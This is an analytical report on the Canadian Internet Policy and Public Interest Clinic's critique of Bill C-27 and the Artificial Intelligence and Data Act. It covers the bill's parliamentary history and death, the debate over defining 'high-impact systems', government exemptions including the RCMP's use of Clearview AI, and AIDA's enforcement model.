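# CIPPIC's criticism of Bill C-27 and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

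## What was Bill C-27, what did CIPPIC say to Parliament about it, and how did the bill die?

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, would have replaced Canada's private-sector privacy law and created the country's first federal law on artificial intelligence. The Liberal government introduced it in June 2022, and it died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, while still before a House of Commons committee. The Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC) at the University of Ottawa was among the bill's critics. It describes itself as Canada's first and only public interest technology law clinic, and its lawyers and law students work on privacy, free expression, intellectual property, telecommunications and the governance of data and algorithms. CIPPIC published two reports on the bill in June 2023, and its former director, Vivek Krishnamurthy,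 testified before the committee that October.

### Three acts in one bill

The government wanted to replace the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which dates from 2000. Under PIPEDA, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, an independent officer who reports to Parliament, could investigate a complaint and publish findings but could not order a company to do anything. The government had already tried to replace PIPEDA with Bill C-11 in 2020, but that bill lapsed with the 2021 election.

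The official summary on openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* describes the three separate laws in Bill C-27. Part 1, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), would have governed how businesses collect, use and disclose personal information. François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister who sponsored the bill, told the House in November 2022 that the Commissioner would gain the power to order a company to stop collecting or using data, and that people could have their data deleted or moved to another organization. He was proudest of the provisions on children, which would have classed minors' personal information as sensitive and required businesses to handle it to a higher standard. The CPPA also included a legitimate interest exception, which would have let an organization use personal data without consent where its interest outweighed the harm to the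 person.

Part 2 would have set up a Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal. The tribunal would have heard appeals from the Commissioner's decisions and imposed the fines, which the Commissioner could only recommend. The committee's review of the bill stalled over the tribunal.

Part 3 was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). It would have required companies that design, develop, supply or run AI systems across provincial or national borders to reduce the risks of harm and biased output from "high-impact systems". The bill left the definition of that term to later regulations. AIDA would also have prohibited building AI with illegally obtained personal information and supplying a system whose use causes serious harm. The minister would have enforced the act with help from an AI and Data Commissioner inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED),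 the department that sponsored the bill.

Combining privacy and AI in one bill had some logic. Krishnamurthy testified that the CPPA would govern the data that goes into AI systems, while AIDA would govern how people use those systems (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 092*, 2023). That connection did not settle whether one committee could study both subjects properly.

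### From second reading to committee

A minister introduces a federal government bill in the House of Commons at first reading. At second reading, MPs debate the bill's principle and vote on it. If they approve, the House sends the bill to a committee, which hears witnesses and then begins clause-by-clause study, voting on each clause and proposed amendment. Shortly before the study of C-27, the law firm Gowling WLG noted that members could amend the bill to serve its purpose better but could not extend its scope or alter the principle the House had approved. After committee, a bill must still pass report stage and third reading in the House, and then go through the Senate.

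C-27 moved slowly from the start. According to the Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*, Champagne introduced it on 16 June 2022, but second-reading debate did not open until 4 November and took six scattered sittings. On 24 April 2023 MPs approved the bill in principle and sent it to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (the industry committee). They voted twice, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, because the New Democratic Party (NDP) had asked the Speaker to separate the AI part from the rest. Both parts still went to the committee for a single study.

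CIPPIC's reports came out seven weeks after that vote. The committee could still amend the bill, but the limit on scope already applied and may have prevented it from granting one of CIPPIC's requests, that AIDA cover the federal government as well as business.

### What CIPPIC put on the record

CIPPIC (2023) announced both reports on 15 June 2023. In *Planned Obsolescence*, Liauw and Krishnamurthy (2023) compared AIDA with the European Union's proposed AI Act. They asked for a definition of "high-impact system" in the law itself, coverage of the federal public sector, and an independent regulator. In *Every Child Left Behind*, Hua and Krishnamurthy (2023) compared the CPPA with children's privacy codes in the United Kingdom and California. They wanted companies to put the best interests of the child first, set children's privacy settings to high by default, and carry out data protection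 impact assessments. In these assessments, a company reviews in writing the risks to people before it collects or uses their data.

Melissa Liauw and George Hua, who are named on the covers, were third-year law students interning at the clinic. CIPPIC says they did most of the writing, with assistance from Krishnamurthy as director. The reports are nonetheless written in the clinic's name ("CIPPIC believes", "CIPPIC therefore calls on the federal government"), and CIPPIC published them as its own. Both are short comparisons of legal texts, so their persuasiveness depends on how well the foreign laws were chosen and read.

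Krishnamurthy appeared at the industry committee's meeting 92, on 26 October 2023, alongside fellow academics Colin Bennett, Michael Geist, Brenda McPhail and Teresa Scassa. By then he had left the University of Ottawa for the University of Colorado Law School, and the committee listed him "as an individual". He told members that CIPPIC had published two reports while he was director, then spent his opening five minutes on children's privacy, presenting the three recommendations from *Every Child Left Behind* and the argument that the federal government has the constitutional power to adopt them. He discussed AIDA only in answer to questions.

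Where Krishnamurthy repeated the reports, he was giving positions the clinic had published four months earlier. On other points he went further, and those views are best read as his own. He said that AIDA should forbid some uses of AI outright, which is not among the three recommendations in *Planned Obsolescence*. He also said he agreed with everything Bennett and Geist had said before him, which included a call to bring federal political parties under the privacy law. None of the clinic's six recommendations covers that subject. On impact assessments, he began with "we believe" and then corrected himself to add that he believed it personally.

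CIPPIC is not known to have submitted a brief to the committee in its own name. It also did not sign the recommended AIDA amendments that OpenMedia, a digital rights group, published with two other organizations and six individuals. McPhail signed them, but Krishnamurthy did not. MPs therefore heard CIPPIC's case mainly from Krishnamurthy, who no longer worked at the clinic.

Near the end of the hearing, Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal MP, asked Krishnamurthy whether he saw significant improvements in the bill and what would happen if it failed. Krishnamurthy said it was "undoubtedly" better than existing law, but added, "I'm not sure we should settle for a C+ bill". He said Canadians deserved A+ privacy protection and that amendments could get them there. He did not say what would happen if the bill failed, only that political attention is scarce and that MPs should do their best if this was their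 only chance.

Krishnamurthy's grade was milder than some other panelists' judgments. McPhail said many critics wanted AIDA reset rather than revised because it was so fundamentally flawed. Geist conceded that something was better than nothing but proposed shelving the AI part for the time being. Krishnamurthy still favoured amending it, as both reports had. However, his grade covered the whole bill and he justified it on privacy grounds. Earlier in the hearing he had mentioned "the many weaknesses of AIDA". Liauw and Krishnamurthy had been blunter, warning that Canada risked enacting an AI law that would be obsolete from its first day.

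### Hearings on an old text

The witnesses on 26 October were commenting on a bill that the government had already said it would change. At his first appearance before the committee that autumn, Champagne described a series of amendments and said that members would get the wording only at clause-by-clause study. On 28 September Rick Perkins, a Conservative MP, proposed that the committee pause its work until the minister produced the text, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. According to IT World Canada's *Opposition still demands full wording of planned federal privacy, AI laws*, Joël Lightbound, the Liberal chair, had to break a tie at a later session to keep the opposition from halting testimony, and members demanded the amendments by that Friday.

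When Krishnamurthy and the others testified, they had the wording of some privacy amendments. For AIDA they had only what Geist called "essentially a memo from the minister", which listed the kinds of system the government meant to treat as high-impact. Geist, a law professor at Ottawa who had first testified on privacy legislation in 1999, said that withholding the text had broken the hearings, because witnesses were "basically commenting on an old bill". Krishnamurthy did not make this complaint himself, but he agreed with Geist's entire opening statement, which included it. The lack of text certainly affected CIPPIC, because one of the clinic's main objections concerned a missing definition. The minister had since begun to supply that definition, but nobody outside government could yet examine its wording.

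Geist and Scassa also objected to the size of the package. Each witness had five minutes to address what Geist counted as two bills, perhaps three, and he called it one of his hardest committee appearances in a very long time. He suggested two separate studies, possibly by different committees. McPhail added that AIDA had received virtually no public consultation before the government put it into the bill. Turnbull answered that AIDA had gone through more than 300 consultations. McPhail was talking about the period before June 2022, and Turnbull gave no dates, so his figure does not refute her claim.

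### Stuck on clause 2

The industry committee held 21 meetings on the bill between 26 September 2023 and 14 February 2024. It was due to begin clause-by-clause study on 8 April but never got beyond clause 2.

Clause 2 contained the entire CPPA, and Lightbound told members that there were 156 amendments to it, in a session transcribed on openparliament.ca. By 27 May the committee was on a Conservative amendment numbered CPC-9, and members resumed work on it in September, after the summer break.

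CPC-9, whose text appears in the industry committee's *Minutes of Proceedings, Meeting 136* (2024), would have removed the tribunal's role. The Privacy Commissioner would have imposed penalties directly, and a company that disagreed would have gone to court for judicial review. The Conservatives regarded the tribunal as an extra layer of bureaucracy. Expert witnesses had disagreed about the tribunal a year earlier. Geist thought that a properly expert tribunal might speed up final decisions because courts would defer to it, whereas under PIPEDA a judge could start a privacy case from scratch. Scassa replied that Parliament could end those fresh hearings by amending the law, without creating a new body. She also worried that the tribunal would overturn findings that the federal Commissioner had reached jointly with provincial counterparts. CIPPIC's six recommendations did not address the question.

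The Liberals had a minority government and held five votes on the committee to the opposition's six. All three opposition parties disliked the tribunal, so the government would probably lose a vote on CPC-9. Perkins accused the Liberals of using up five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings with talk to avoid that result. In the industry committee's *Evidence, Number 136* (2024), Turnbull denied any filibuster and said that members had been asking officials for clarity, but he acknowledged "an impasse". Champagne had told reporters in Montreal that the opposition was slowing the bill down.

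Other business also took up time. On 27 May members argued over summoning witnesses in an unrelated affair involving a federal green-technology fund. The last meeting on the bill, on 26 September 2024, ran for an hour and three quarters. Members spent most of it on the same fund, electric vehicle subsidies and who was to blame for the delay, which Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois called "everybody's fault and nobody's fault at the same time". The chair sent the departmental officials home early.

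Three days earlier, the committee had agreed to study credit card practices for two weeks while the parties negotiated over the tribunal, and to return to C-27 on 21 October, according to its *Minutes of Proceedings, Meeting 135* (2024). Parliament's list of meetings shows no such return. Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments* reported that on 21 November, with the parties still divided, the committee confirmed that the study would stay paused until at least February 2025.

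### Prorogation

Bill C-27 died on 6 January 2025, when the Governor General prorogued Parliament on the prime minister's advice. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session, and government bills that have not received royal assent by then lapse. MPs can vote to revive such a bill in a later session of the same Parliament, but this Parliament never sat again, and an election followed in April 2025.

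Prorogation was the immediate cause of the bill's death and had nothing to do with its content. MPs never voted C-27 down. By January 2025 the bill was more than thirty months old. It was still in committee because second reading had taken ten months, the first hearing came five months later, and the committee then spent months on the tribunal. AIDA might have failed even without prorogation. In September 2024, NDP member Brian Masse said the committee probably could not get to the AI part and see it through the Senate even if Parliament ran its full length.

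Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) argue in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* that AIDA was a series of missed opportunities that delayed the act so much that it died. The committee's record only partly supports this. AIDA did slow the hearings, because members spent weeks fighting to get the text of amendments and had to divide their time between two large subjects. But the 2024 deadlock was over the privacy half of the bill, and the committee never reached AIDA's clauses.

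## Why did CIPPIC object to leaving "high-impact system" undefined?

The missing definition mattered because most of AIDA's duties fell only on companies responsible for a "high-impact system". CIPPIC wanted Parliament to define the term in the act itself, and in November 2023 the minister proposed amendments that would have done much of this.

### AIDA as introduced

The bill defined an artificial intelligence system broadly, as any technology that works at least partly on its own to process data about human activities, through machine learning "or another technique", and produce content, decisions, recommendations or predictions. Both a spam filter and a program that analyzes cancer scans fit that description. The government meant the label "high-impact" to identify the systems that needed closer control.

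*Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), written for the Library of Parliament, explained how the rules for high-impact systems worked. Anyone responsible for an AI system, from its designer to its operator, had to assess whether it was high-impact. If it was, they had to take measures against the risks of harm and biased output, and monitor whether the measures worked. They also had to keep records and notify the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, "material harm". Anyone who offered or ran the system had to publish a plain-language description of it. A company convicted of breaking these rules faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater.

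"Harm" meant physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to their property, or economic loss. "Biased output" meant output that treats someone worse, without justification, on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race or sex.

Section 5(1) described a high-impact system as one that "meets the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations", which cabinet would make after the bill passed. In a March 2023 House speech, recorded on openparliament.ca, Green MP Elizabeth May complained that this was tautological and asked when MPs would know what the bill meant. As Charland and colleagues noted, regulations would also settle what counted as "material harm", and the bill did not define "serious harm".

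Leaving the term undefined followed the framework approach, in which Parliament passes general duties and leaves the key definitions and details to later regulations. ISED defended this approach in March 2023 in the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. It argued that regulations would let the government specify precisely which systems needed control, keep the rules compatible with foreign ones such as the EU's, and update them as the technology advanced. Regulations would also help the government avoid "undue impacts on the AI ecosystem".

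The document indicated that the criteria might include the severity of possible harm, the scale of use, harm that had already happened, whether people could realistically opt out, whether another law already dealt with the risk, and the age and social or economic position of those affected. ISED named four kinds of system that interested it: tools that screen people for jobs or services, biometric systems, systems that influence behaviour at scale, such as content recommenders, and systems critical to health and safety, including self-driving vehicles.

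### CIPPIC's case for a definition in the act

Liauw and Krishnamurthy called ISED's explanation "unacceptable", arguing that the whole point of the act was to deal with the risks of high-impact systems. They overstated this slightly, because AIDA's criminal offences and its rule on anonymized data applied to other systems too, and they acknowledged elsewhere that "most, but not all" of the substantive provisions concerned high-impact ones. But the main duties to reduce risk, publish a description and report harm would have applied to nobody until cabinet set the criteria for high-impact systems.

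CIPPIC also argued that individuals and businesses could not tell whether AIDA covered a given system. To find out, a small company would have to consult the act, the regulations and the companion document. ISED's plan partly addressed this concern. It allowed two years for consultation and drafting after royal assent, so AIDA would take effect no sooner than 2025 and no company would have to classify its product before the criteria existed. But companies designing products in 2023, and the MPs who had to vote on the bill, still faced uncertainty.

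The companion document could not fill the gap, because it had no legal force. Liauw and Krishnamurthy thought its list of factors was sound and wanted Parliament to move that language into the act. Someone who wanted a lighter law than CIPPIC did could also object to the missing definition. Barry Sookman (2023), a technology lawyer, asked in *AIDA companion document overview and questions* whether AIDA would hold back innovation with duplicated rules and harsh penalties. He also found the factors vague and the document without "legal significance whatsoever", and he objected that AIDA lacked parliamentary oversight.

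Liauw and Krishnamurthy argued that a definition would help with ISED's aim of staying compatible with foreign rules. Their model was the EU AI Act as the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, in which they counted 44 defined terms, against nine in AIDA. The count is a crude measure, since a law can define many terms and still leave its central one vague. It also slightly overstates how much AIDA defines, because the nine include the empty definition of "high-impact system". *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) reproduces the nine definitions alongside the later changes.

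The EU's proposal, a better comparison, sorted AI systems into four levels of risk. It banned systems that posed an unacceptable risk. High-risk systems could be sold, but with extensive duties on documentation, monitoring and compliance. A system was high-risk if it was, or was part of, a product already under certain EU safety rules, such as a medical device or a toy, or if its use was listed in Annex III. Limited-risk systems carried some transparency duties, and the EU only encouraged makers of minimal-risk systems to follow voluntary codes. A company could get a fair idea of where its product stood by reading the proposal, but not by reading AIDA.

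### Where the case was weaker

CIPPIC's own definition would not have given companies much certainty. Liauw and Krishnamurthy proposed that high-impact systems should be those with "a high or substantial impact on the rights of Canadians". A company would still have had to decide what counts as substantial and which rights matter. The wording may also have been too narrow, because property damage and financial loss count as harm under AIDA but do not obviously affect anyone's rights. The proposal looks better when combined with their other request, that Parliament write the assessment factors into the act, though companies would still have had to interpret the standard.

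Liauw and Krishnamurthy also reported criticisms of the EU model, including that it was too prescriptive and poorly suited to general-purpose AI. A general-purpose model can write code, summarize a medical file or rank job applicants, so it is hard to classify under a law that sorts systems by intended use. These critics thought AIDA's neutral wording would adapt more easily. Liauw and Krishnamurthy did not answer them, but argued that if even the stronger European proposal had drawn criticism, AIDA must be worse. That conclusion does not follow from the criticism that the EU model was too prescriptive, because AIDA specified less.

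The EU's approach was also less fixed than the contrast suggests. The 2021 proposal allowed the Commission to add uses to Annex III later, within areas set out in the law. Much of the technical detail would come from standards bodies, and Liauw and Krishnamurthy themselves warned that those bodies might write weak standards. Both systems left room for updates, but the EU's legislators would vote on a starting list and on limits to later changes, while Canada's MPs would vote on neither. CIPPIC's objection is strongest in this form, which does not require Parliament to foresee every use of AI.

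### Bans, and duties for lower-risk systems

Krishnamurthy took the comparison further at the October 2023 hearing, recorded in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023). He said AIDA should identify some uses as "beyond the pale", forbid them, and match its other duties to the level of risk. AIDA's criminal offences depended on how a person behaved. For example, it was an offence to release a system knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, if it then caused such harm. Krishnamurthy wanted Parliament to ban certain uses in advance, whatever the intentions of the people behind them.

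He also thought that lower-risk systems should carry some duties. He told MPs that the European law presumptively governed all AI systems, including those whose developers had shown the risk to be low. This was a stronger claim than he and Liauw had made in June, when they described voluntary codes for low-risk systems and oversight of "most" others. Regardless of what the European law does, if a law regulates only one class of system, a company has an incentive to argue that its product falls outside that class, and if it succeeds, none of the law's duties apply to the product.

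Brenda McPhail, who testified beside him, offered the Toronto Police Service as a Canadian model. It had consulted the public and sorted AI tools into low, medium and high risk, plus a category too dangerous to use. A tool had to be assessed before it could be classed as low-risk. McPhail told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that looking only at high-impact systems, however the bill defined them, would miss harms to communities and groups. AIDA's definition of harm covered only individuals.

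### The November 2023 amendments

On 28 November Champagne sent the committee the full text of his AIDA amendments. In the accompanying letter and guide, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) acknowledged that the most consistent feedback from stakeholders and parliamentarians had been a request for more clarity. Under the new definition, a system was high-impact if at least one of its intended uses "may reasonably be concluded to fall within a class of uses" in a schedule to the act. The schedule listed seven:

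- decisions about employment, including recruitment, pay and dismissal;
- decisions about whether to provide a service to someone, of what type, at what cost and in what order of priority;
- biometric identification without consent, and biometric assessment of behaviour or state of mind;
- moderating or ranking content on online platforms, including search engines and social media;
- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices already covered by other rules;
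- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them;
- assistance to police and other peace officers in law enforcement.

Cabinet could add, change or remove classes by regulation, without returning to Parliament. Before making a change, it would have to weigh the severity and extent of possible harm, effects on human rights, the circumstances of the people affected, and whether another law already regulated the use adequately. CIPPIC had asked for such factors in the act, and several came almost directly from the companion document. However, they governed only changes to the list, so a company would not use them to classify its own system.

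The list's services class was broad enough to cover much ordinary commercial software, and the definition set no minimum level of risk. ISED responded that a low-risk use within a class would need "correspondingly minimal mitigation effort". The list also omitted self-driving vehicles, which ISED had named as a system of interest in March.

The amendments set separate duties for developers of general-purpose systems, defined as systems designed to be used, or adapted for use, in many fields and for many purposes, including ones their developers had not foreseen. Before release, a developer would have to assess the foreseeable harms, take steps against them and test those steps. It would also have to make its best efforts to ensure that the public could identify AI-generated text, images, audio and video. A qualified third party would then check the developer's compliance. The amendments did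 not explicitly require this outside check for high-impact systems, so a developer could have needed an independent assessment for a chatbot but not for a hiring tool.

The amendments' separate rules for general-purpose AI largely met the objection that a list of uses could not cover it. The amendments also included one part of Krishnamurthy's wider argument, requiring any AI system that a person could mistake for a human to identify itself as AI, whatever its level of risk. But they did not ban any particular uses outright, and they dropped the original rule on anonymized data, which had also applied beyond high-impact systems.

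### Business and academic reactions

Businesses had pressed for changes before the text of the amendments appeared. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada said companies worried about the cost of working under different definitions in different countries. Developers feared being held responsible for their systems after release, when they might no longer control them. In response, the amendments moved AIDA's definition of AI closer to one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and gave developers and operators separate duties. The department was summarizing its own consultations to support its amendments, so its account is better evidence of what companies asked for than of whether they liked the result.

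Michael Geist's best-known objection also came before the full text. Responding to the minister's outline in October, he told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that he found the inclusion of search and social media algorithms "very puzzling". He accepted that AI in hiring, health, finance and policing needed rules, and he wanted more transparency from search and social media companies. But he saw no reason to treat their algorithms like a police system and knew of no other country that did so.

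ISED kept the class, arguing that ranking and moderation systems shape what people see, can silence minority groups whose language the software misreads, and can harm children through feedback loops. McPhail said that recommenders might or might not belong in the law, but that the public had never discussed the question. Geist was only partly right on the international point. In June 2023 the European Parliament had voted to put the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms on the EU's high-risk list, though the final EU law left them out.

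### A hiring tool under the three sets of rules

Suppose an Ontario company sells employers across Canada software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Discrimination is a known risk of such software, and the Government of Canada cited a large multinational whose résumé-screening system had discriminated against women.

Under AIDA as introduced, the software is clearly an AI system, and both the vendor and the employers that run it are responsible for it. Each must assess whether it is high-impact, but the act gives them no criteria for doing so. The companion document names employment screening as a system of interest, so a careful lawyer would advise the vendor to expect coverage. But the lawyer would be predicting future regulations, which might exempt, for example, small employers or tools that only sort applications.

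The amended version makes clear that the act covers the vendor's tool, because recruitment is in the first class on the schedule. The vendor must assess the foreseeable harms, test its safeguards, make sure the tool works reliably and write a manual. Employers must have people oversee the tool and publish a description of how they use it. If they have reason to suspect serious harm and an assessment confirms it, they must stop using the tool until they have better safeguards. But many of these duties apply "in accordance with the regulations", so the vendor still does not know exactly what it must do.

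The EU's final AI Act, adopted in 2024, also classifies recruitment tools as high-risk if they filter applications or evaluate candidates. A vendor can avoid this label if its tool performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. Ranking candidates generally counts as profiling. Employers must tell applicants when they use a high-risk system. The amended AIDA had no such requirement, so an applicant would have had to find the system's description on a website.

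The Act as adopted set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses on the Annex III list. Both dates are later than 2025, the earliest year in which ISED expected AIDA to take effect.

The difference that mattered to Krishnamurthy was that the EU bans some systems the amended AIDA would have allowed. If the software also judged candidates' emotions from their faces in video interviews, the amended AIDA would have treated it as high-impact and allowed it. Since February 2025, the EU has banned AI that infers emotions from biometric data in the workplace, except for medical and safety purposes, and the Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment.

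### Amend the bill or start again?

Liauw and Krishnamurthy asked Parliament to amend AIDA, and the November text suggests they were right that amendment could work, at least on the definition. In five months the government went from an empty definition to a list that a company could use.

Those who wanted to shelve or restart AIDA objected more broadly to rushing the law. Geist told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that MPs should be comfortable with their choices still being the rules in 2035 or even 2040, because Parliament rarely revisits this kind of law. He wanted them to "get it right rather than to get it fast". McPhail thought that discussing amendments to a bad bill before the public had worked out what an AI law should do did Canadians a disservice. Her written submission still proposed specific amendments, including new definitions of harm and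 bias.

In his November letter, Champagne argued that delay would leave AI unregulated in Canada for many more years, and that expectations would be hard to change once the technology had spread. He also argued that uncertain rules would keep investors away. His first point was fair, and it also supported CIPPIC's preference for amendment.

But the scale of the amendments supported Geist's side. They replaced all of AIDA's original duties, in sections 6 to 12, and added a category of AI that the bill had not mentioned. MPs had approved the bill in principle seven months earlier without seeing any of these changes.

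## Whom would AIDA have covered, and who would have enforced it?

AIDA would have regulated private business but not the federal government's own use of AI. It would not have bound the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, even though the November 2023 amendments listed police work among the high-impact uses of AI. CIPPIC wanted the act to cover both business and government, and wanted someone other than the innovation minister to enforce it.

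### What the act left out

Section 3 of AIDA, as Charland and colleagues summarized it, excluded "government institutions" as the federal Privacy Act defines them. It also excluded any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the minister of national defence, the head of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, or the head of the Communications Security Establishment, the electronic spying agency. Cabinet could have added the head of any other federal or provincial department or agency to this list by regulation. The exclusion also exempted some private work, such as software a company built under the defence minister's direction.

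Liauw and Krishnamurthy thought it made "little sense" to regulate companies but not government, given how much power the RCMP and the border agency have over people's lives. The EU's 2021 proposal covered public bodies as well as companies. Its exceptions were narrower than AIDA's, applying to systems solely for military purposes and some that foreign governments and international organizations used under law enforcement agreements. *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, a 2022 commentary on the bill from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, had already argued that AIDA should cover government institutions, and CIPPIC's report cited it.

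Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada replied in November 2023 that government operates in a different legal context. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms binds it more strictly than it binds companies, and the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the public service, already directs its use of AI. The Charter argument is legally correct but less convincing in practice, because people who do not know that a department used AI on their file are unlikely to bring a Charter claim. AIDA would instead have required operators to assess risks in advance and publish a description of what their systems did.

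### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. It covers systems that make, or help officials make, decisions affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether a person may enter Canada.

Before launching such a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment places the decision on one of four levels, depending on how seriously and how permanently it could affect people's rights, health or finances, or an ecosystem. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) sets heavier duties at each higher level. From level II, the department must tell people that it uses automation and have at least one qualified expert review the system. At levels III and IV a human must make the final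 decision, and level IV systems also need the Treasury Board's approval.

The Directive's safeguards are real, and AIDA had no equivalent to some of them. But CIPPIC objected that they could disappear, and Liauw and Krishnamurthy called the Directive "merely a regulation that a future government can easily undo". ISED described it as a policy, which supports CIPPIC's point because the Treasury Board can rewrite a policy without Parliament's approval. The government also polices itself, since the Treasury Board decides what happens to a department that ignores the rules.

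The same flexibility has allowed improvements. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extended the rules to internal matters such as hiring and employee security screening, and required departments to publish their assessments before launching a system.

But the Directive still has large gaps. It covers about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own statute. National security systems are also exempt, although in the guide the government asks departments to follow as many of the Directive's requirements as they safely can. A separate watchdog, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, has since notified ministers and the heads of the spy agencies of its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial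 Intelligence in National Security*.

### The RCMP and Clearview AI

CIPPIC cited the RCMP's use of Clearview AI as evidence that the Directive was too weak. This American company had copied more than three billion images from websites without the consent of the people in them. When a customer uploads a photograph, Clearview's software maps the face mathematically and returns similar faces with links to the pages they came from.

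According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021), the RCMP bought two Clearview licences in October 2019, and its members also opened 17 free trial accounts. In January 2020 the RCMP wrongly told the Commissioner's office that it had not used Clearview. It changed its answer the following month, after news that someone had stolen Clearview's client list.

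The RCMP said at first that it used Clearview's tool mainly to identify and rescue sexually abused children. It reported 78 uses, but Clearview's records showed 521 searches. The RCMP said that one "use" could involve several searches for the same person. The Commissioner thought this was possible but did not accept it as an adequate explanation. Only about 6% of the searches appeared to come from the unit that identifies child victims, and the RCMP had not accounted for about 85%.

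Section 4 of the Privacy Act lets a federal institution collect personal information only if it relates directly to one of the institution's programs or activities. The Commissioner reasoned that only lawful activities count, and concluded that the RCMP broke the Act by obtaining images that Clearview had collected in breach of PIPEDA. The RCMP disagreed, arguing that section 4 did not expressly require it to check whether a supplier had followed the law. It still agreed to improve its training and its vetting of new technology. The RCMP's *Response to the Report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2021) confirmed that the RCMP stopped using Clearview in July 2020, when the company ended its Canadian operations.

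Liauw and Krishnamurthy correctly wrote that the Directive "did not prevent" this, but the Directive applied only to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, about six months after the RCMP bought its licences. At the time it also covered only services to people outside government, and a detective's photo search fits that description poorly. The case therefore shows that the Directive's scope was too narrow, but not that its safeguards fail where they apply. The Directive may now cover a similar purchase, because the government's guide lists facial recognition that singles people out for extra scrutiny as an example of a covered system.

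AIDA would have exempted the RCMP, as a government institution, but it would probably have covered Clearview, which was selling its service across a border. AIDA would also have exempted suppliers' products that were under the control of certain bodies. The RCMP was not one of those bodies, although cabinet could have added it. The original bill left open whether Clearview's tool was high-impact, but the tool fell within two of the classes listed in the amendments, biometric identification and assistance to police. ISED confirmed that AIDA would apply to high-impact systems that companies sold to the police.

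Covering only the vendor would have left much of the problem unaddressed, because the RCMP would not have had an operator's duties, such as publishing how it was using the system. Publication would have been especially useful here, since the RCMP had at first denied using the system.

AIDA was also poorly suited to dealing with what Clearview did wrong. Its definition of harm did not mention loss of privacy. Its ban on building AI with illegally obtained data applied only if someone had committed an offence to get the data and the company knew or believed this. Breaking a privacy law is not always an offence, so the ban did not cover all data obtained in breach of privacy law.

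### How enforcement would have worked

Under AIDA as introduced, the minister would have handled a complaint that the résumé-ranking software from the earlier example marks women down. Charland and colleagues summarize the process.

The minister could order the vendor to hand over its records if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact tool could produce biased output, and could order an audit if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the vendor had broken the act. The vendor would pay for the audit, whether it carried out the audit itself or hired an independent auditor. The minister could then order the vendor to fix the problems the audit found. If a high-impact system created a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using or supplying it. The minister could file any of these orders in the Federal Court, which would make them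 enforceable as court orders.

AIDA would have allowed the minister to name a senior official in the minister's own department as AI and Data Commissioner, but would not have required it. The minister could have delegated any power to the commissioner except the power to make regulations.

The act also provided for administrative monetary penalties, which a regulator can impose without a trial. However, cabinet first had to make regulations setting out which breaches could be penalized and by how much. Until then, the government could seek a fine only by prosecuting, either on indictment, which is for serious cases, or through the simpler summary conviction procedure. The maximum fine for an organization was the greater of a fixed sum and a share of its gross global revenue in the previous financial year.

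| Offence | Maximum on indictment | Maximum on summary conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the duties in sections 6 to 12, or obstructing or misleading the minister or an auditor | Organization: $10 million or 3% of revenue. Individual: a fine set by the court | Organization: $5 million or 2% of revenue. Individual: $50,000 |
| Using illegally obtained personal information, or releasing a system that causes serious harm or defrauds the public | Organization: $25 million or 5% of revenue. Individual: a fine set by the court, prison for up to five years less a day, or both | Organization: $20 million or 4% of revenue. Individual: $100,000, prison for up to two years less a day, or both |

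For the offences in the first row, a company could avoid conviction by proving it had taken due care. The maximum fines were large, but prosecution is a slow and severe response to a missing record or a late notice. Administrative penalties suit such breaches better, and the bill left those penalties to cabinet.

### The case for an independent regulator

Liauw and Krishnamurthy based their argument on 2014 guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They read it as strongly favouring a regulator that is structurally separate from government and works at arm's length. A regulator should not have conflicting goals, and independence matters more where the government has a stake in the outcome.

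ISED's mandate includes attracting investment, improving innovation and increasing Canada's share of world trade. The official deciding whether to act against an AI company would therefore have worked for a department that wanted the industry to grow. Liauw and Krishnamurthy saw a potential conflict of interest, though they did not allege that ISED had favoured anyone. They saw no reason to accept that conflict when the same bill left privacy enforcement to a commissioner who reports to Parliament.

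CIPPIC's comparison with Europe is less persuasive. CIPPIC urged Canada to "follow the European model" of an independent or external regulator. But by its own description, the EU's proposed AI board was advisory, and each country would "establish or designate" its own authority to enforce the law. That description does not rule out a country choosing a body close to its government.

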